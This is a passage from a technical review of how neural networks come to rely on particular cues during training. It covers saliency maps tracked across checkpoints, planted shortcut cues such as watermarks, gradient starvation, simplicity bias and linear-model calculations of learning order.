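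Beylier and colleagues used a home-made version of Pong to control the reward more tightly. They added a second ball that earned nothing in one version and a point for each hit in another. In both versions, and in one with a single ball, relevance went first to the displayed scores, then to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle and last to the player's own paddle, which became prominent as play improved. Doubling the ball's size greatly increased its relevance even before training began, so part of any difference in relevance between large and small objects is not due to learning.

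After training, the second ball had the most relevance when hitting it earned points, and the first ball had the most when hitting the second earned nothing. Beylier and colleagues then gave 20 networks from each version 100 trials in which the paddle could reach only one of the two balls. The networks mostly went for the ball with more relevance on their maps, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this preference. The ball that earned nothing still had some relevance at the end of training, and the networks trained with it went after it in some trials.

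## Evidence from networks that learn to classify

A classifier learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, so researchers can sometimes work out before training which cues predict the labels. The clearest recent series of this kind uses number sequences instead of photographs.

### Elliptic curves and small primes

Yidi Qi made the series for a tutorial in the collection by Howard and colleagues. The network's task, taken from number theory, was to distinguish elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − x, and its rank describes how many solutions it has among the fractions. The equation y² = x³ − x has only three (x is −1, 0 or 1, and y is 0), and its rank is 0. The equation y² = x³ − 2 has infinitely many, all of which follow from x = 3 and y = 5 by a standard construction, and its rank is 1.

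It never receives the equation. Its input is one number for each of the 1,229 primes below 10,000, and that number depends on how many solutions the equation has when only remainders after division by the prime count. For a prime p there are usually about p + 1 solutions, including one extra point "at infinity". If there are N, the number is

(p + 1 − N) / (2√p)

which lies between −1 and 1. A curve with 95 solutions at p = 101 gives 7/20.1, or about 0.35.

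A single curve's sequence looks like noise, but the average over many curves of the same rank is a wave, a phenomenon known as murmuration. The waves for rank 0 and rank 1 are nearly mirror images, and they are furthest apart at small primes. Computing these averages doesn't require a network, so they give an independent indication of where in the sequence the useful information lies.

Qi used 17,340 curves, 9,323 of rank 0 and 8,017 of rank 1, and set aside 3,468 of them for testing. The trained network classified 99.88% of the test curves correctly, or all but about four. Qi averaged the gradient maps over the test curves that the network assigned to each rank. The averaged maps were noise at epoch 1. By epoch 4 they were smooth, with waves at primes below about 4,000, and by epoch 7 they were concentrated on small primes, mostly those below 2,000, which make up a quarter of the sequence.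 With 512 curves per batch, seven epochs took fewer than 200 weight updates.

A few photographs of cats could not support as strong a conclusion. The murmurations indicated in advance which primes a competent network might use, whereas people usually decide what a bright patch on a photograph means after seeing it. Averaging the maps also helps, because a prime such as 101 has the same place in every curve's sequence, while a cat's face is in a different place in each photograph. Each average covers more than 1,500 curves, which shrinks any independent variation between curves about 40-fold, so the noise at epoch 1 must come mainly from the weights. However, because the maps keep the sign of each derivative, averaging would hide a prime that raised the score for half the curves and lowered it equally for the rest.

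Some features of the maps would probably appear on any task. Qi attributes their smoothness to the convolutional filters, which apply the same weights all along the sequence. A fully connected network with about as many weights classified 99.13% of the test curves correctly, but Qi notes that such networks do not produce smooth maps. The maps for the two ranks also became mirror images, which Qi considers the correct pattern for a two-way decision based on signed numbers. However, with the usual two-class loss, each training step changes the last-layer weights of the two scores by equal and opposite amounts, which alone pushes the maps towards mirror images.

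This leaves the position of the peak as the most informative result. Qi warns that although the maps show the network giving most weight to the region where the known signal is strongest, they don't show that it discovered murmurations. Someone who had never heard of murmurations could conclude from the maps only that small primes matter. Qi also trained a transformer on just the first 100 primes, and it got 99.51% right, so the small primes carry nearly all the information the task needs. That result doesn't test which primes the convolutional network uses. Swapping the values at large primes between curves of different rank, at each checkpoint, would test this directly.

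### Maps that narrow whether or not the network generalises

The narrowing by itself is weak evidence of sound learning. Terzieva and colleagues trained networks on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Throughout training, they computed LRP and Grad-CAM maps for both training images and new ones, and reduced each map to its norm and entropy.

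The norm of the LRP maps rose during training and their entropy fell, so the maps became stronger and more concentrated. This happened both on Fashion-MNIST, where the network fitted the data well, and on CIFAR-10, where it slightly overfitted, meaning it began to learn details of the training pictures that do not carry over to new ones. Maps can therefore become as concentrated in a network that is memorising as in one that is learning something general.

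The correlations between these measures and the networks' performance differed with overfitting, which is compatible with the main result. If accuracy on new pictures stops improving while entropy keeps falling, the correlation between the two weakens even though the maps are developing as before.

The small size of the pictures may partly explain why Grad-CAM's values were too volatile to give significant results. In a network that halves a 32-pixel picture three times, the last convolutional layer has a grid of only 4 by 4 cells. A map spread evenly over all 16 cells has an entropy of 4 bits, and one spread evenly over two cells has 1 bit. A change in a few cells can therefore move the entropy across most of its range from one checkpoint to the next.

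### Gradients added up over a whole run

Saliency can also compare entire inputs. Yi, Grøvik and colleagues (2019), in *MRI Pulse Sequence Integration for Deep-Learning Based Brain Metastasis Segmentation*, trained convolutional networks to outline tumours in brain scans. This amounts to classifying every pixel as tumour or not. For each patient the network received four kinds of MRI scan, aligned so that a given pixel showed the same spot in the brain:

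- BRAVO, taken after an injection of contrast agent
- CUBE, taken before the injection
- CUBE, taken after the injection
- FLAIR, which doctors often use to find swelling and other fluid

For each kind of scan k, Yi and colleagues added up the absolute gradients of the loss L over all the pixels xᵢ and all the training steps s so far:

Cₖ(t) = Σₛ₌₀ᵗ Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

The four networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the batches. The BRAVO scan often ended with the largest total, which makes sense because experts had used it to draw the correct outlines. But the curves differed between runs.

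Yi and colleagues then trained four more networks with input dropout, which blanks out each scan with a probability of 25% at every step so that the network learns to work without it. The runs now looked alike, with the totals for BRAVO and both CUBE scans growing at about the same rate and the total for FLAIR lagging behind. Some of the variation between runs therefore comes from the training procedure, and changing that procedure can largely remove it.

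They also tested one of the dropout networks with one kind of scan missing. Its score for finding tumours was 45 out of 100 with all four scans.

| Missing scan | Score |
|---|---|
| BRAVO | 37 |
| CUBE before injection | 38 |
| CUBE after injection | 42 |
| FLAIR | 44 |

FLAIR matters least according to both the test and the gradients. The test also separates the other three, which looked about equally important from the gradients. Yi and colleagues think the later CUBE scan is easier to do without because BRAVO, also taken after the injection, contains similar information. A sum of gradients cannot show that one input could replace another.

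The running total is poorly suited to dating when a network begins to use a cue, because it can never fall and so still includes any early reliance that the network later dropped. Suppose scan A contributes 10 units per step for 100 steps and nothing afterwards, while scan B contributes 5 units at every step. From step 101 only B contributes, but its total doesn't reach A's until step 200.

The gradient of the loss also shrinks as the network improves. For a pixel with two possible labels, it equals 1 − p times the gradient of the difference between the two scores, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. That factor is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. The totals therefore mostly reflect the early steps and the difficult pixels, and a curve that has levelled off may only mean that the network is now usually right. Plotting the gradients of the scores at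 each checkpoint, without adding them up, would avoid both problems.

### Pictures of what the network responds to

Three other studies visualized what networks' filters, units or class scores respond to at different points in training. These visualizations can indicate which features were available to the network at the time, though they are not saliency maps.

Zeiler and Fergus visualized a random selection of features in each of five layers. For each feature, they took the photograph that activated it most strongly, set every other activation in the layer to zero, and worked back to the pixels one layer at a time. At each stage they returned values to the positions from which pooling had taken them, set negative values to zero, and applied flipped versions of the filters. In the trained network, a feature's activity dropped sharply when a grey square covered the part of the photograph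 shown in its visualization, which supports the method.

The upper layers took 40 to 50 epochs to settle, far longer than the lower ones. A saliency map of a class score depends on all the layers, so it could keep changing long after the early filters have stopped. The exact epochs may partly depend on the training schedule, because Zeiler and Fergus lowered the learning rate by hand whenever the validation error stopped improving, which changed the step size while the upper layers were developing.

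When Zeiler and Fergus looked at the first layer during training, they saw that a few filters dominated the rest, so they began to scale down any filter that grew beyond a fixed size. They describe this as crucial, especially in the first layer.

Punjabi and Katsaggelos used activation maximisation on four ImageNet classes (tree frogs, flamingos, pool tables and hamburgers). They had 1,300 photographs of each class and held back 400 of the 5,200 for validation. They trained two VGG-16 networks, one starting from random weights and the other from weights already trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, except for a new last layer with four outputs.

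| Validation accuracy | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 6 | Epoch 8 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 60% | 80% | 88% | 89% | 93% at epoch 23 |
| Pretrained start | 59% | 89% | 91% | 96% | 96% at epoch 14, 93% at epoch 20 |

After one epoch, the two networks were almost equally accurate, although one had started with filters that could already distinguish 1,000 kinds of object.

By epoch 4, the randomly initialized network's picture for pool tables contained a strong horizontal coloured line, perhaps from the boundary between the felt and the wooden rail, and its picture for frogs contained green lines. These pictures became more complex but never looked much like the objects, even at 93% accuracy. The pretrained network's pictures had something like frog eyes by epoch 8 and a row of red balls by epoch 14. Punjabi and Katsaggelos conclude that a network develops features only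 as complex as its task requires. The pictures fit that conclusion, but they show only what raises a class score the most, so a network could have a filter for frog eyes that contributes too little to the score to appear in them.

Punjabi and Katsaggelos's account of overfitting has less support. By epoch 20, the pretrained network's validation accuracy had fallen from 96% to 93%, while its training loss was still falling. The frog eyes now appeared in the pictures for other classes, and the flamingo necks appeared in those for frogs and pool tables. Punjabi and Katsaggelos suggest that overfitting might harm a classifier by confusing features in this way, and say that the idea needs more testing. Their evidence is one late checkpoint from one run, and the fall in accuracy amounts to about 12 of 400 photographs. For the randomly initialized network, they showed pictures only from epochs at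 which accuracy had improved, so readers cannot tell from those pictures whether the same confusion occurred there.

In later work on a much larger scale, Kuntala, Ponce and colleagues synthesised over a million pictures for the hidden units of a convolutional network during training (*Understanding Learning Dynamics of Neural Representations via Feature Visualization at Scale*, 2023). The network learned without labels through SimCLR, a method that makes two altered copies of each photograph and trains the network to produce similar outputs for copies of the same photograph and different outputs for copies of different photographs.

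The alterations included random colour changes in one version of the training but not in the other. With the colour changes, the features in the upper layers grew more diverse throughout training. Without them, the lower layers had more diverse features and the upper layers developed less. A plausible explanation is that two copies of a photograph usually have the same colours, so a network can often match them by colour alone unless the training changes the colours.

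### Shortcuts planted in the training data

None of these photograph studies established for certain which cues their networks were using. Planting a shortcut brings researchers closer to knowing, because they decide where it is and how reliably it predicts the label. The ideal experiment would track the shortcut's saliency throughout training, starting with the untrained network. Recent work on images has mostly compared fully trained networks, but its results are still relevant to interpreting saliency maps made during training.

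*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes classifiers of horses and zebras trained with a shortcut, a watermark, on different proportions of the pictures. It ranks 12 parts of the image by their relevance in LRP maps. With 25% of the pictures watermarked, the watermark's average rank was already about 2.3, but accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between test pictures with and without it. At the highest proportion, the rank had improved only to 1.5, but the difference in accuracy was 50 points because the network was relying on the watermark alone. If training time has a similar effect, a watermark could become prominent on the maps well before it does serious harm, so its rank would be a good early warning but would measure the harm poorly.

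*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a comparable design, adding a patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10. The test pictures are ships with the same patch. If the network has learned to use the patch as a shortcut for recognizing dogs, it increasingly mistakes these ships for dogs. These mistakes provide a way to check the saliency maps that does not depend on how the maps look.

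Such a check matters because a watermark can be bright on a network's saliency maps even when using it would not help the network classify the images. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs to train, validate and test convolutional networks. In the first version of the data, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had it, so it did not help predict the class. The third had no watermarks.

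The networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark. Clark and colleagues measured performance by the probability that a network rates a random dog as more doglike than a random cat. This was 0.92 on test pictures with the same pattern of watermarks, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The maps hardly reflected this reliance on the watermark. Clark and colleagues computed the relative relevance of the watermarked area with five methods, including two kinds of LRP. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this relevance, while how the network had been trained explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge filter, which involves no learning.

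This makes it very hard to tell from a shortcut's brightness in the saliency maps when the network began to use it. Comparing the maps with those of the untrained network may not solve the problem, because a network that learns to detect edges could respond to any crisp watermark, even one that doesn't help it classify. It would be safer to train a second network with the watermark equally common in both classes, and to date the onset from when the watermark becomes clearly brighter in the first network's maps than in the second's.

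The maps were partly right, however, because the networks' outputs did depend on the watermark region to some extent. The performance of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when a watermark appeared equally often on both animals. But the bright region does not show that these networks had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, so a watermark that consistently favoured "dog" would look the same as one that disturbed the scores in no consistent direction. Signed maps of the dog score minus the cat score might have separated the training conditions better.

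The choice of test pictures creates another difficulty. In an exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every car in the training set has a white 5 by 5 pixel marker in the top left corner, and no cat has one. On marked test pictures, the brightest point of the map was at the marker in 96% of gradient maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. On unmarked pictures, it was in the same, now empty, corner in 56% of gradient maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps. The textbook concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector when the marker is absent, because averaging the gradients smooths out noise.

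That averaging also makes Grad-CAM highlight regions that have no effect on the output, so its success here may not carry over to other tasks. As with Google PAIR's watermarked cats, probe images without the marker are a poor basis for dating when the network begins to use it, and here the estimated onset could also differ greatly between methods.

### Following attributions from checkpoint to checkpoint

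The closest match to the ideal experiment uses text. Dhayalkar put an artificial marker that matched the label at the start of 80% of the training texts, then measured the marker's share of the attribution in 200 of them after each epoch. The share peaked near epoch 3 of 5, while accuracy on texts without markers stayed high. The attribution measurements therefore showed a change that ordinary validation did not show. Five epochs give only a rough estimate of when the change happened, and the result of Clark and colleagues suggests adding a control in which the marker appears equally often with both labels.

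*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) compares medical image classifiers at only two checkpoints: one after transfer learning, when a pretrained network has been adapted to the new task, and one after further fine-tuning. The analysis leaves out 924 pictures (27.5%) so that both network designs used for the selection classified every remaining picture correctly at both checkpoints. Any change in their maps therefore happened while the answer stayed the same, which is the case that the COSE score of Daroya and colleagues misses. The study used two methods closely related to Grad-CAM, and it argues that stability is a property of the network and method together. A map that stays the same between checkpoints therefore doesn't prove that the network still uses the picture in the same way.

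Researchers have also begun to track attributions across the checkpoints of large language models. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected cases in which Olmo-3-7B-Think chose a wrong word or part of a word at step 1,000 of fine-tuning. They used a form of LRP to estimate how much each part of the prompt contributed to the score difference between the wrong choice and a better one, and repeated this at 12 later checkpoints. The largest shift came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Some of this may be a selection effect, since cases chosen because the model failed on them at one checkpoint will tend to look better at the next.

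### Cues that have no region of their own

A watermark is a convenient cue for saliency maps because it occupies its own part of the picture, which texture and colour often don't. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) covered each CIFAR-10 photograph with one of ten textures. A bright patch on a frog in a saliency map could therefore mean that the network was using either the frog or the texture over it.

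Park and colleagues therefore tracked the networks' classifications instead of maps. They tested the networks on conflict pictures, in which the object belongs to one class and the texture to another, such as a frog under the texture used for ships. They first trained two kinds of convolutional network on pictures whose texture matched the object 10% of the time, which is no better than chance. These networks classified 30.5% of the conflict pictures by object and 6.8% by texture. Park and colleagues then continued training on pictures in which the texture was a strong clue to the object. After one epoch, those figures were 4.7% and 82.7%. After 48 epochs, the networks classified every conflict picture by texture.

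Most of the switch took place within a single epoch, so a series with one checkpoint per epoch would not have shown how it unfolded. Earlier training mattered before the switch. Networks whose first textures had matched the object 75% of the time already chose the texture's class in 74.7% of the conflict pictures. But one epoch with a reliable texture undid most of the other networks' advantage.

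Li and colleagues' coloured digits pose the same problem for saliency maps, because a digit's colour and shape are in the same pixels. Adding random noise to the images increased the network's reliance on colour, and training with smaller batches reduced it, so both settings probably affect when the network begins to rely more on shape than on colour.

*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) tests cues in natural photographs by editing them. An image generator changes one property of a photograph in small steps, such as the colour of a cat's fur, and the method measures how strongly the classifier's output responds. The study applies this to eight image classifiers during training. The method can track a property that a saliency map could not isolate in any region, as long as the generator changes only that property. An instruction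 to darken the fur might also alter the lighting or the background, and the classifier could be responding to those changes.

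## Why some cues are picked up before others

In several of these series, one cue appears before another, such as a digit's colour before its shape, or the ball before the paddle and the tunnel in Breakout. The usefulness of each cue doesn't explain the order on its own. Even a model small enough to solve by hand picks up some cues before others, and it shows how an informative cue can fail to appear on the maps at all.

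### One weight per cue

Consider a model without hidden layers whose inputs are the cues themselves, x₁, x₂ and so on. Each cue averages zero over the training set, cue i has variance λᵢ, and no two cues are correlated. The model's output is Σ wᵢxᵢ, the right answer is Σ wᵢ\*xᵢ, and the loss is half the average squared difference between them. Because products of different cues average out to zero, a gradient step of size η changes each weight by

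ηλᵢ(wᵢ\* − wᵢ)

Every step closes the same fraction, ηλᵢ, of the gap that remains. From a start at zero, and for small steps, this gives

wᵢ(t) = wᵢ\*(1 − exp(−ηλᵢt))

A weight gets halfway to its target in ln 2/(ηλᵢ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the variance of the cue. With η = 0.1, that is about 7 steps for a cue with variance 1 and 69 for a cue with variance 0.1. The second cue may matter just as much to the right answer, and takes ten times as long only because it varies less from picture to picture.

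Because the output is a weighted sum, the gradient map is the list of weights, and a series of gradient maps shows how each weight changes during training. But a cue's share of the map's total can fall even when its weight does not. For example, if both targets are 1, the strong cue's share falls from 91% after the first step to 50% at the end.

A cue's size affects how early it is learned, much as its variance does. Suppose n pixels all carry the same value z and the target is z. Each training step adds the same amount to all n weights, so their sum grows n times as fast as the weight of a single pixel would. The weights stop growing when they add up to 1, which leaves each at 1/n. A large cue can therefore be learned early and still look dim in a saliency map. Relative relevance is an average per pixel, so it may rank a large cue below a tiny one that the model learned much later.

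### Two cues with the same information

Now suppose that one cue is z, with variance 1, the other is a fainter copy, 0.3z, and the right answer is z. Either cue is enough by itself, with a weight of 1 on z or 3.33 on the copy. The output is (w₁ + 0.3w₂)z, so the remaining error is proportional to

e = 1 − w₁ − 0.3w₂

and each step adds ηe to w₁ and 0.3ηe to w₂. From a zero start, w₂ is always 0.3 times w₁. Both stop growing when e reaches zero, which happens when 1.09w₁ = 1. The weights settle at 0.917 for z and 0.275 for the copy.

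If onset is defined as a weight of 0.5, the copy never reaches it. If the same model were given only the copy, the copy's weight would pass 0.5 after about 18 steps. The copy is fully informative and not especially hard to learn, but the stronger cue removes the error before the copy's weight can reach 0.5. A threshold at half of each weight's final value would hide this difference, because both weights cross it at the same time, after about 6 steps.

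How much the model seems to use the copy depends on the method. The copy accounts for 23% of the gradient total but only 8% of the output, and gradient times input also gives 8%. Greydanus and colleagues' blur maps use half the squared change in the output. With that measure, setting each cue to zero in turn gives the copy a share of 0.8%.

The starting weights also matter. If w₂ starts at 1 instead of 0, training ends with weights of 0.64 on z and 1.19 on the copy, so the copy is now brighter than z on a gradient map. Both runs end with perfect answers. This is one way networks that differ only in their random seed can come to rely on different cues.

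The exponential law also holds for an idealised deep network, one that is extremely wide and trained on squared loss. Its error splits into components that each shrink as exp(−ηλt), where λ is an eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a training step on one picture changes the output for another. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed training sets in which most examples contain a shortcut. They proved that in linear networks, components aligned with larger groups of examples have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

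They also made a gradient map for each component of a small convolutional network. In one dataset, 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 and 5% of those from 5 to 9 had a 3 by 3 patch in a corner. The maps of the components predicted to be learned fastest were bright on the patch. For birds photographed against land or water, the maps of the fastest components were bright on the background. These maps were ordered by predicted speed rather than made at successive points in training, so they only predict what a training series should show.

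### Predictivity and availability

Even before training, some cues can be easier to extract from a deep network's activations than others. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measured this with pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained a linear probe, a single layer of weights, to identify each property from the activations of an untrained network. Colour was the easiest to identify, then shape, then texture. The probe got the colour right every time when it used the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet.

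They then trained networks on pictures in which two properties each predicted the label perfectly. Colour was easier to read out of the trained networks than shape, and shape was easier than texture, as in the untrained networks. In some layers, the property that was harder to read out became even harder to read out than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. In the linear model, by contrast, the fainter copy gained some weight.

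A second experiment made the easier cue less reliable. Each input was a string of 32 binary numbers. Half of the numbers carried an easy cue, which one linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard cue, which requires a nonlinear computation. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue matched only 80% of the time.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a cue's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the correct label by itself, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They varied availability by increasing the cue's scale or by applying nonlinear transformations that made it harder to extract. They then compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data, and counted as bias only the network's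 extra reliance on the more available cue. Networks favoured a less predictive cue when its scale was large enough relative to the other cue's, and deeper networks were more biased.

The effect also appeared in pictures. Hermann and colleagues placed a circle and a square at random positions, with colours that predicted the label. When the circle was larger, a ResNet-18 classifier relied on it too heavily, even when the square was more predictive. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds against the wrong background.

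Linear models showed little of this bias, which is consistent with the calculation above because Hermann and colleagues measured reliance at the end of training. In the model with uncorrelated cues, variance changes only how fast the weights are learned, and both eventually reach their targets. Scale affects the outcome only when cues are perfectly redundant, and their cues were not. For wide two-layer networks, they also proved, with some approximations, that ReLUs create a lasting bias towards the more available of two equally predictive cues. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the proof is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

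### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, instead of squared error. With this loss, even unrelated cues compete. In a two-class network, as with Yi and colleagues' brain scans, each image's gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. Once the network recognises a cat in a picture by its bell with 99% confidence, that picture contributes only a fiftieth as much to learning the cat's face as it did when the network was guessing, even if the face is clearly visible.

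*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in the case where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. They proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a very wide network.

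Pezeshki and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses two crescent-shaped groups of points that curve around each other, so a network has to use both coordinates to separate them. When they moved the groups just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor several standard forms of regularisation changed this.

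A proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes large output scores to keep the network from becoming so confident that the gradients vanish. In a test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the network had to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 94.6%, but 40.4% on the group with the worst results. Adding the penalty raised the worst group's accuracy to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%.

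Their result on coloured digits should be treated more cautiously as evidence of starvation. Accuracy on test pictures with mostly reversed colours rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. However, a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape predicted the training labels only 75% of the time and colour about 85%. A network could favour colour simply because it predicted the labels better.

The penalty did not remove the colour cue. On blank pictures with only the colour left, networks trained with and without the penalty both followed colour and were right 9.4% of the time. When a digit was present, only the network trained with the penalty followed shape. A cue that stays bright on a saliency map therefore does not prove that a remedy has failed.

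Lim and colleagues dispute how much of the problem comes from overconfidence. They found that the preference for shortcuts can persist when a penalty controls the outputs, and they trace part of it to variation within each group of examples. In a special case of their linear model, the final weight on the cue of group k is

πₖm / (σ² + πₖm²)

where πₖ is the group's share of the training set, m is the strength of its cue and σ² is the variance within groups. Take m = 1, with 45% of the examples in one group and 5% in another. If σ² is 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05. If σ² is 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.98, and the imbalance almost disappears. The loss here is squared error, so this imbalance does not need cross-entropy. A best-fitting linear model would have it too, which is why it doesn't count as bias in Hermann and colleagues' sense.

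### Shortcuts that slow the sound cue and outlast it

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied the competition between cues using cues whose difficulty they could set exactly. Their inputs were strings of +1 and −1, and each cue was a parity, the product of certain entries. Changing any one of these entries flips the product, so a parity of ten entries is much harder to learn than a parity of four. The ten-entry parity always matched the label, while the four-entry parity matched it 90% of the time.

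The network learned the four-entry parity first. The size of the resulting slowdown follows from the factor 1 − p. Once the network gives 90% probability to whatever the shortcut indicates, the factor is 0.1 on the 90% of examples where the shortcut is right and 0.9 on the other 10%. The average is 0.18, compared with 0.5 at the start, so the push towards the harder cue is 36% as strong as it would be without the shortcut. For a shortcut that agrees with the label a fraction λ of the time, the ratio is

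4λ(1 − λ)

At 99% agreement, the push to learn the harder cue is about 4%. It reaches zero only if the shortcut is perfect, and the networks did eventually learn the harder cue even at 99%. A cue that a network has not begun to use by the last checkpoint may therefore still be learned with more training.

The two cues ended up in largely separate groups of neurons. When the shortcut was highly reliable, its neurons kept their weights long after the network had learned the correct rule, but those weights shrank when the shortcut agreed with the label only about 60% of the time.

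A network can learn the shortcut and the correct rule at the same time, as happened when Qiu and colleagues used staircase functions. These functions add up a sequence of ever longer products, so learning a short one helps with the next. Some methods for removing shortcuts assume that an early checkpoint relies only on the shortcut, and they failed here. An early saliency map likewise can't be assumed to show the shortcut alone.

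Recent work confirms much of this account. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* follows a two-layer ReLU network throughout training and proves that an easier spurious feature delays learning of the valid one. It also finds that the network can learn the two features during overlapping periods. Its evidence that the spurious feature persists and that the features are encoded in separate groups of neurons comes from experiments, not the proof.

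A network may not keep using a cue after picking it up. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), networks trained on coloured digits with a high learning rate had neurons whose use of colour grew and then dropped after a single large update. The paper's likely explanation is that the network had misclassified digits with the unusual colour. A saliency curve for colour could therefore rise and fall several times in one run, and its first crossing of a threshold would be weak evidence of lasting use.

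### What counts as simple

People often summarise these findings as simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple things first. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) tested this on a realistic scale in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*. They trained a ResNet50 classifier on ImageNet for 90 epochs and extracted 10,000 features from its second-last layer. A feature counted as simple if linear probes could recover it from early layers. To estimate when the network learned a feature, they measured how well a probe could recover it from the second-last layer at each earlier epoch.

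Complex features tended to appear later, with a correlation of nearly 0.5, so complexity accounts for about a quarter of the variation in timing. The simple features included detectors of sky, lines and watermarks, while whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. A cat classifier could therefore plausibly detect a watermark before whiskers. However, Fel and colleagues started from the features of the final network and looked for them at earlier epochs, so their timing data leave out any shortcut that the network picked up and later dropped.

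The features that mattered most to the output were not especially simple after the first epoch, but they were by epoch 90, partly because the important features themselves became recoverable from earlier layers during training. A cue can therefore become simpler for a network after the network starts using it.

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that researchers use several notions of simplicity that aren't equivalent. Fel and colleagues count layers, Qiu and colleagues vary the degree of a parity, and others look at how rapidly a function varies across its inputs. Unless researchers fix a definition in advance, they can easily call whichever cue the network learned first the simple one.

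Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, define simplicity by description length, which is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to correct its errors on the training set. Suppose that a shortcut takes 50 bits to state and is right 90% of the time, so that correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per example, and that a perfect rule takes 1,000 bits to state. The perfect rule gives the shorter total only when there are more than about 2,000 examples. Marty and colleagues found a similar shift from shortcuts to more accurate rules in networks as their training sets grew. Because this shift depends on the amount of data rather than the number of training steps, a network trained on a small dataset might never begin to use the better cue, however long it trains.

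Networks do not always learn the shortcut first. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits to which they had added one bright pixel whose position revealed the label. Although the pixel is the simpler cue to a person, the network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent relied on the digit alone for a long time, and the pixel became important only later. A possible reason, based on the linear model, is that a digit covers many pixels while the added cue covers one. Monin's networks, also trained on images with a single revealing pixel, showed a similar delay.

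The order changed with the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Muon, a recent optimizer, rescales each update to a layer so that its strong and weak directions are about the same size. With Muon, the network began to use the pixel earlier and ended up relying on it more than on the digit. With a brighter pixel, the network trained with ordinary gradient descent instead relied on it too much, and the one trained with Muon did better on digits without the pixel. The point at which a network begins to use a cue therefore depends on the combination of data, network and optimizer.

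### Gradual growth and abrupt stages

In the linear model, every informative cue begins to gain weight at the first step. A second layer can change this. Give each cue a path with two weights in a row, u and v, so that the model multiplies the cue by w = uv, and start both weights at 0.01. For small steps, w then grows at the rate

dw/dt = 2ηλw(w\* − w)

The rate is proportional to w, so a tiny weight grows very slowly at first and then much faster. The table below gives the approximate number of steps to reach 10%, 50% and 90% of the target, with η = 0.1 and w\* = 1.

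| Model and cue | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, variance 1 | 1 | 7 | 23 |
| One layer, variance 0.1 | 11 | 69 | 230 |
| Two layers, variance 1 | 35 | 46 | 57 |
| Two layers, variance 0.1 | 351 | 461 | 570 |

When the strong cue reaches 90% of its target, the weak cue has reached 21% of its own in the one-layer model but only 0.03% in the two-layer model, so the two-layer model learns the cues one after the other. The time a cue takes also depends on the starting weights. If u and v start at 0.001, the strong cue takes 69 steps to get halfway to its target instead of 46.

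Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why a wide range of networks learn in stages. A saddle is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero but some directions still lead to a lower loss. Training slows down near a saddle, so the loss plateaus, and speeds up as the weights move away. At each saddle the network behaves like a smaller one, and each escape increases the number of units that do distinct work. The units in a convolutional network are filters, so a network with hundreds of filters might first act as if it had one, then two, and so on.

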